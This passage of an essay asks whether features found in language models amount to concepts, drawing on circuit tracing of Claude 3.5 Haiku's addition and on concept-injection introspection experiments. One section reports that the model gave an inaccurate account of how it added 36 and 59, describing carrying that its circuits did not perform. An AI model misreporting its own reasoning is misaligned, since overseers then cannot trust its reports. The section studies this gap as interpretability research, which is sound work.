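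Cutting a furnace's fuel pipe leaves a house cold, just as removing the thermostat's strip can, but the pipe does not indicate the temperature. To tell the two apart, one has to predict something that only the strip's role explains, such as that warming the strip will stop the furnace and warming the pipe will not. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers do the same for networks by stating what operation they think a component performs, then predicting which later quantities will change and when, and which will stay the same.

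### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* The "papers" feature seems to respond to a token, whatever the word means in context. With a probe it is harder to say, because, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, success shows only that the activity contains something correlated with the property. A probe for tense might respond to typical verb endings. Sentences such as "They put the cups away yesterday" and "They put the cups away every day" would help, since only the rest of the sentence reveals the tense.

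2. *Does the system normally use it?* The past-tense task gave the networks nothing to gain from knowing the tense. BERT's final step hardly uses phrase boundaries, but deleting them in earlier layers might show that BERT needs them there. The untrained network has no successful behaviour in which to use anything.

3. *For how many purposes?* The "papers" feature serves none. Researchers could attach ten trained classifiers to it and give it ten, which shows that being available for many purposes is different from having them.

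4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* When a probe labels a past-tense sentence as present, the researchers' instrument has made the mistake, and the network need not have made one. The "papers" feature has no standard to fall short of until somebody trains a system to rely on it.

5. *What can the system infer with it?* An untrained network can infer nothing from "papers". A trained one should expect sanding after "abrasive papers" and footnotes after "academic papers". Researchers could save a model at many points in its training, ablate its "papers" feature at each point, and see when these expectations begin to depend on it.

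## An addition feature that works in many contexts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that, unlike the untrained network's "papers" feature, seems to work in many contexts. It helps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, add 36 and 59. It is also active when the model fills in an astronomical table, a column of costs and the year of a journal article.

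The feature comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the model's blocks of neurons compute, rather than to rebuild a layer's activity, so researchers can trace how earlier features contribute to later ones. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, researchers then check it by changing features in the model itself.

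### How the model adds 36 and 59

At the equals sign in "36+59=", the model works on two things in parallel.

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
2. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
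3. Together, the results pick out 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

The feature that pairs the two last digits, here called "the 6+9 feature", is the one that also appears in other contexts. Lindsey and colleagues call it a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explain why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. If the two numbers contribute $u(a)$ and $v(b)$, the total is $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + k$, where $k$ is a constant. Suppose that a feature should fire whenever the sum is 5, so for 1+4 and for 2+3. Then

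$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions. If both totals on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature will also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. No single feature can therefore go straight from two numbers to their sum, but lookup features for particular pairs can bridge the gap.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their natural values. Inverting the features for the 6 in 36 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the exact digits are weak evidence. Suppressing the 6+9 feature and others like it spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

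### The same feature outside written sums

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6+9 feature also fired on many ordinary texts with no plus sign in them.

| Text | What the model has to add | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "36+59=" | 36 and 59 | 95 |
| Astronomical table | 6 and about 39 | 45 |
| Column of costs | 26 thousand and about 9 thousand | 35 thousand |
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | 1959 and 36 | 1995 |

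Lindsey and colleagues read the figures in the astronomical example as the minutes at which measurements began and ended. They look more like the Sun's position in degrees, minutes and seconds on successive days, but the calculation is the same either way. In the column of costs, they explain the next entry, $35,820, as $26,880 plus $8,970, but that sum is $35,850. The column is inconsistent, rising first by $8,970 and then by $8,940. Neither $26,880 nor $8,970 ends in 6 or 9, so the feature's label fits only if one counts in thousands and rounds.

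The citation is to a volume of *Polymer*, a journal that began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. The citation doesn't mention 1960. In the attribution graph, features for journals that began around 1960 and for journals that began in a year ending in 0 combine with five features that also appear in plain sums.

Suppressing the 6+9 feature changed the predicted year, mainly through its effect on later features for the sum. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed 1995 to 1998, which has the correct last digit because 9+9 is 18. If the model had merely memorised this article's date, the swap would have had no reason to produce 1998. The swap was also much more precise than clamping the bridge feature, since it changed only the last digit of the year. The case comes close to meeting Brandom's demand for inference, because neither the volume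 number nor the founding date determines the year by itself.

The graph leaves out two impressive steps before the addition: recognizing that a volume number calls for addition and finding the right year to add it to. Lindsey and colleagues leave these steps to future work. Their method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which control what information moves between tokens. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it revealed only a small fraction of the mechanism.

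### Many inputs or many uses

Calling the 6+9 feature well integrated could mean two things. *Convergence* is when many different inputs lead to the same state. *Multiple use* is when a system uses one state for different purposes, and the state's effect depends on what else is active.

A good detector can have a lot of convergence. A household alarm might respond to smoke, heat and carbon monoxide and still do nothing except sound. The bridge feature also shows convergence when it responds to several languages and to photographs. The thermostat's strip and the frog's prey signal lack multiple use.

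The examples in the table are mostly evidence of convergence. The feature makes the next number end in 5 both in dating an article and in filling in a cost, which a reader would see as different tasks. The "coff" feature likewise had the same effect in texts about cafés and funerals.

A different set of features provides better evidence of multiple use. Given the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model correctly continues with 27. According to the attribution graph, the features for 4+5 push the model towards outputting "9", which would be correct for a plain sum. When other features detect a further step in the expression, the 4+5 features also feed into a path that uses 9 as an intermediate result. The bending of the thermostat's strip doesn't have different effects suited to different settings.

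Lindsey and colleagues say only that this graph suggests a general strategy. Researchers could test the 6+9 feature in the same way with the prompt "(36+59)*2=", whose answer is 190. If the model uses the 6+9 feature to compute the intermediate sum, replacing that feature with the 9+9 feature should change the answer to 196.

Human concepts have more uses than this. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, stresses that people use concepts to work out what is true or what to do when nothing in front of them prompts it. A concept also gives access to a rich body of information. For example, the concept of Paris lets someone recall that Paris is the capital of France. The citation example shows a little of this, since the model had to supply 1959 itself. But these experiments connect the 6+9 feature only with a last digit, not with other facts about 15, such as that it is three times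 five.

### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans's generality constraint is stricter. *The generality of particular thought* explains that, under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, that *a* is H and so on, and that *b* is F, that *c* is F and so on, within some reasonable range. For example, someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is tired must also be able to think that Ann is tired and that Bob is tall.

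The paper rejects the strong version of the generality constraint and defends a weaker one. A weaker version can require only that a concept combine with some others, not with every suitable concept the thinker has. Carruthers (2012) argues that even invertebrates satisfy the versions worth accepting, and so have genuine concepts. Evans introduced the constraint for theories of human thought, and philosophers later used it to test who has concepts. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments using it this way face problems unless they specify a version.

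The 6+9 feature cannot meet the strong version. It is like a single word for "six plus nine", so the 6 can't be separated out and reused in 6+8 or 6×9. The features that feed into it are better candidates. A feature for numbers ending in 9, for example, presumably also feeds into the 9+9 feature, so it takes part in more than one combination.

The 6+9 feature meets the weaker version, because the model combines it with an estimate of size in a sum and with a founding date in a citation. But this test is not demanding, and the frog's prey signal may also pass it, since it combines with many locations.

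Strictly, the constraint applies to thinkers, not to their parts. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing the whole model. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found separate groups of features for the operation (giving an opposite), the word's meaning and the language. When they replaced only the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". The replacement features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese.

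This is the kind of recombination that Evans had in mind, but only across two operations, two adjectives and three languages. The swap started to work only when the synonym features were about four times as strong as on an ordinary prompt about synonyms, and the researchers set them to six times their strength on that prompt.

### How widely models reuse their parts

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how far such reuse extends. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. A person who can add 44 and 22 can also add forty-four and twenty-two, so these models generalize much less well than people do.

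For each format, the researchers identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers. The overlap with the set for numerals averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, on the measure that Karne used for features. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share about a quarter of their neurons. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish. When a model hardly used its numeral neurons on a problem in words, it almost always got the problem wrong.

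Reuse looks more extensive in problems a model can solve. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B that the model uses for all three. They then took problems that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

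The copied activity came from layers where the model was already computing the answer in the successful run, so it may have carried the answer across. If so, the result shows that the rest of the model uses these neurons' activity in the same way in each format, but not that the neurons perform the same computation. When Naganna and colleagues classified what the shared neurons respond to, such as a range of numbers or a particular remainder, 53.9% of those for addition had the same classification in all three formats. The average across the four operations was 30.6%.

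Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The tasks included copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying an invented rule and translating a word. A few features recurred across tasks. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

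Hoang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time in many prompts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Of the 239 features they had selected across tasks and SAEs, only three changed the scores in a consistent direction. An inconsistent effect could count for or against a feature. A feature that helps the model copy should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another, and multiple use requires effects that vary to suit the context. But a feature with no single role would also have scattered effects.

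There is evidence for the second possibility. *PULSE* (2026) uses SAE features to identify which worked examples in a prompt help a model with a task. Of the features used for exactly two datasets, 44.1% counted in an example's favour in one and against it in the other. The share that counted in both directions was 60.9% for features used for three datasets and 75.0% for four. If a coin toss had decided the direction for each dataset, the figures would be 50%, 75% and 87.5%. So a feature's role in one task was a poor guide to its role in another, although its role in the researchers' scoring method may not match its role in the model's own processing.

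### How the model says it adds

After the model answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, and it showed an estimate of the sum's size instead of the carrying the model had described. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process.

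The mismatch is stronger evidence against the model's knowledge of itself than against its having a concept, since people recognise faces without being able to say how. The model's explanation was also partly correct, because it did use the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. Still, people can usually both use a concept and talk about what it stands for, and the process that produced the model's explanation about carrying seems to be separate from the one that produced the 95. Experiments that place a known concept in a model's activity and ask the model about it test the connection between using a concept and talking about it more directly.

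The name "lookup table" raises a different worry, because Yetman contrasts representations with look-up tables, which simply pair each input with an output. A large enough table could perform any finite task, and we would have little reason to credit a system that worked this way with representations. But a table that paired whole texts with their continuations would need separate entries for the sum, the column of costs and the citation, whereas the model uses one entry for all three. Many people also know 6+9 by heart, which doesn't show that they lack a concept of addition.

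### Can more contexts turn a detector into a concept?

If researchers found the 6+9 feature active in a thousand more kinds of text, a critic could still call it a detector, only one with more kinds of input. It is hard to see why the thousandth context would make a difference if the third did not.

A defender can reply that there is no such turning point because people have concepts to different degrees. Fodor assumes that a mind either has a concept or lacks it, which *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues is too crude to explain how people learn. A child who can recite "six and nine make fifteen" has begun to learn addition. She understands more once she can check the answer by counting apples, and still more once she sees that taking nine from fifteen must leave six. It would be pointless to ask which day she acquired the concept. Dennett's enriched thermostat also gained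 its beliefs gradually.

This answers the demand for a turning point, but it also greatly weakens the claim that a model has a concept. If concepts come in degrees, perhaps the metal strip has a concept of cold to a very small degree. The defender therefore has to explain what the better cases have more of. A child makes progress with a sum by connecting it to counting, to subtraction and to problems she has not met before. She makes none by reciting it in a thousand different rooms, so the measure can't be the number of contexts. Measured by its connections, the 6+9 feature is far behind a child who can subtract but well ahead of the strip, because it works together with size estimates and founding dates to produce answers that none of them could produce alone.

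### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* For written sums, the researchers plotted the feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. If the label is exactly right, it fires on 200 of them. The rival label "the answer ends in 5" would cover 1,000. The evidence from other texts is less complete, because it consists of examples in which the feature fired. A list of citations with known founding dates would show how often it stays silent when a 6 and a 9 need adding.

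2. *Does the system normally use it?* Yes, in the plain sum and in the *Polymer* citation, where changing the feature changed the answer. The evidence is better than for the bridge feature, because the replacement changed the year in a way that arithmetic predicts. The interventions still put the model in states that it would not reach by itself.

3. *For how many purposes?* The feature helps to supply a last digit in many kinds of text. The 4+5 example suggests that lookup features can also supply intermediate results, which would be a second purpose.

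4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* Some journals publish several volumes a year, so adding the volume number to a date gives the wrong answer for them. If the model misdated such an article because the 6+9 feature was active, and replacing the feature put the date right, that would be a natural error of the kind Harding's test requires. Naganna and colleagues corrected natural errors in this way, but with groups of neurons. As for self-correction, when Ameisen and colleagues disrupted the last digit, the size estimate kept the answer in the nineties but did not restore the 5.

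5. *What can the system infer with it?* It can get from a volume number and a founding date to a year. An obvious further test is whether the feature also works backwards. Researchers could suppress it and ask for 95−59. If the model still answers 36 as reliably as before, the feature probably stores a step in addition, and the model's knowledge of how 6, 9 and 15 are related lies elsewhere, if it has any.

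## A model asked to report a concept placed in its activity

Researchers had to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds before they could show that it had described its addition wrongly. A model's report about an internal state is easier to check if a researcher put the state there. Lindsey (2026) took this approach with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

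The direction for a word such as "bread" comes from the prompt "Tell me about bread." Lindsey recorded the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ on the last token before its answer, then subtracted the average activity for the same prompt with 100 other words:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\mathbf{h}_b$$

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. No SAE is involved. While the model ran on a different prompt, Lindsey added the direction to its activity in the same layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

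$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$$

The researchers told the model in a prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. They started the injection just before this question and continued it throughout the answer. They counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right word only after reporting the thought.

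Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. After injections in later layers, it sometimes reported the injection only after it had produced the word. In one case it denied detecting anything, mentioned "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

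Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually did not report weaker injections, and stronger ones made its answers about the injected concept, much as clamping did with Golden Gate Claude. When "vegetables" was injected at high strength, its answer included "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

### Copying, disowning and holding back

Lindsey also injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the injected word or a related one when asked what word came to mind, and it could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so the injection had not replaced the text they were reading.

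In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply for it, for example "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect.

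The last experiment involved no injection. Lindsey asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activity matched the direction for "aquariums". The match was closer than when the model was told *not* to think about aquariums, but even with that instruction, the match was often closer than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the match had faded by the final layer, so the model could represent the idea without writing about it.

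### A better version of the steering reply

Steering made toads hunt and made Golden Gate Claude keep returning to the bridge. Injecting "bread" has more varied effects. Depending on the request, the model names bread, copies an unrelated sentence, or accepts "bread" as a word it meant to say. This multiple use is better evidence for a concept than a stronger push towards one subject would be.

It is less clear that a *single* state has all these uses. Naming the word and copying the sentence both worked best when the injection was at the same layer. Injection changed whether the model disowned a word most strongly at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, and had no such effect at the layer that was best for naming. Lindsey computed a separate direction for each layer, so the experiments used different directions for the same word. The aquarium experiment measured a direction but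 did not test what it does.

The results therefore show that the model can use information about bread flexibly, but they do not show that one feature is its concept of bread. This fits the ability view, which attributes the concept to the whole model. A defender of features could reply that the earlier direction normally produces the later one. To test this, researchers could inject the earlier direction, remove the later one, and see which abilities remain.

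### Could the push alone explain the answers?

Pushing activity towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, just as clamping may have made bridge words more likely. This could explain how the model names the right word after saying that it detects a thought, and Lindsey agrees that the naming is unsurprising. But it doesn't explain why the model says that it detects a thought.

The model might say "yes" only because that is the easiest way to start talking about bread. Lindsey tested this by changing the question so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

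An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

In a much smaller open model, however, a general push towards "yes" explains the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy after they corrected for its usual preference for "no". But in that setting, the injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

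The same model did much better at a task without a yes-or-no answer. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, against 50%. A general push towards "yes" can't explain either result. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers.

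Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main test on two of the largest open models, using 821 words. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in its 30 or 50 control trials. But injections also made Qwen agree with other strange suggestions. At one of the better settings, it said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of answers, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to report its own. At the other layers, it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the result.

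### Sensing a disturbance and guessing the word

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is wrong without having any information about what it is. Even at the best layers, Qwen named the right word in only 13.9% of answers and Llama in 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong word, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

Stopping the injection early also affects detection and naming differently. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the question, Qwen reported an injected thought about as often as when the injection continued into the answer. But for injections in the later layers, it mentioned the right word much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The right word therefore seems to come largely from continued injection during the answer.

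In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that fits this account. Normally, a group of late "gate" features pushes the model to answer "No". An injection activates many earlier features that suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers injected a concept but held the gates at their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the right word when made to name one fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

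The mechanism develops late in training. Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The low success rates of finished models may understate what they can do. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that subject as an injected thought. When they offered "manipulation by text" as a third answer, the models still could not tell it apart from injection.

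A system could accurately report that a model's activations were altered without representing the model's own state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity is unusually large. The rule could be right very often, but calling it self-knowledge would add little, just as calling a bimetallic strip a representation adds little unless something uses the strip to stand in for the temperature. This is the detector objection applied to the report instead of the concept.

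Their criticism is mainly about whether models monitor themselves, and a system can have a concept of bread without doing that. To tell whether the model has the concept, we need to know whether its behaviour depends on the injected word being *bread*. If it responds in the same way to bread and to volcanoes, it isn't using what distinguishes them.

### Evidence that the content matters

In the experiment with the unintended reply, injecting "bread" made the model accept "bread" as its intended reply, but injecting an unrelated word did not. A general detector of injected concepts would respond to both, so the model must have used something specific to the word.

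Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide further evidence from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only during an earlier exchange and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what the injection had left in its stored activity. They then gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the right one. If $X$ is the injected concept and $Y$ the one that the model's activity favours, the information that $Y$ gives about $X$ is

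$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The score is 0 bits if the model only guesses and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if it is always right. With the best of 24 prompts, it reached 1.66 bits. The model's activity picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these choices from layer 62 of 64 because the signal weakens before the model answers.

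The prompt mattered a great deal. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a model whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when they first explained how a model might access its earlier states, and the probability of a false alarm was 0.8%. The same explanation made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

A general alarm can't easily explain these results, but producing them may not require much understanding. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may just leave a trace that makes the matching item on the list more likely. Lindsey suggests that the model judges whether it meant a word by comparing the word with its earlier activity. Such a comparison could work for any word, without using the fact that bread is food or that bakers make it. To test whether the comparison uses more than the word itself, researchers could inject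 "bread" and then write "toast" or "bakery" as the model's reply. If the model accepts these more often than "bred", the match depends on meaning and not just sound or spelling.

### When the information does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Given a pair of runs, one with an intervention and one without, the models' reports pointed to the altered run with a probability of about 0.5007, when guessing gives 0.5. Yet probes could detect the intervention from the activity of two of the models, with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. As with tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks, the models contained the information but did not use it in their answers. One model could report interventions almost perfectly after it was trained to do so.

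Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, had more success with models of similar size. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average. The researchers had chosen the most effective layer and injection strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts it located best. Ferrara also altered other parts of the models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

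Random directions of the same size did not work in Zou and colleagues' test. They also worked poorly in Lindsey's, where random injections led to reports in only 9 of 100 trials, even at higher strength. So the models respond to more than the size of the disturbance. They are more sensitive to directions they use themselves, though they often fail to identify which one researchers have changed.

Zou and colleagues also traced the models' choice of token to one or two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. These heads attend to the altered position. When the researchers redirected them to a different token, the models most often reported that token instead.

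### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* Lindsey computed the direction for "bread" at a point where the model was about to talk about bread. It might therefore stand for "bread is what I will talk about next", which would also explain why injecting it makes the model accept "bread" as intended. To separate the two, researchers could measure the direction in passages that mention bread in passing and in passages that are about to turn to it.

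2. *Does the system normally use it?* The experiment with the unintended reply gives some reason to think so, because the model seems to consult its earlier activity when it judges whether it meant a word. Ablation would be a better test. Researchers could let the model choose a word freely, remove that word's direction from its earlier activity, and see whether it now disowns its own choice.

3. *For how many purposes?* The model can name an injected word, ignore it while copying a sentence, or rely on it to judge whether a reply was intended. No earlier case includes such different uses, although these results come from directions in more than one layer.

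4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* When the model accepts a word that Lindsey wrote for it, it is wrong about its own past, and the injected state caused the mistake. Models with vision could make a different mistake, by reporting an injected concept as something in a picture. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates these possibilities by asking for the visible object and the injected concept in the same answer. As for correction, Opus 4.1 withdrew its denial after writing "amphitheaters", which comes closer to Allen's test of noticing a mistake than anything the pigeons did. But it had its own words to go on, and Lindsey did not test whether noticing the mistake helped it to avoid the next one.

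5. *What can the system infer with it?* Accepting "bread" as intended because of an earlier thought about bread looks like a simple inference, but a check for matching patterns would have the same result. Researchers could instead inject "bread" or "denim" and ask whether the thought is about something people eat. The right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, so neither a general alarm nor a push towards "yes" would be enough, and the model would not have to name the word.
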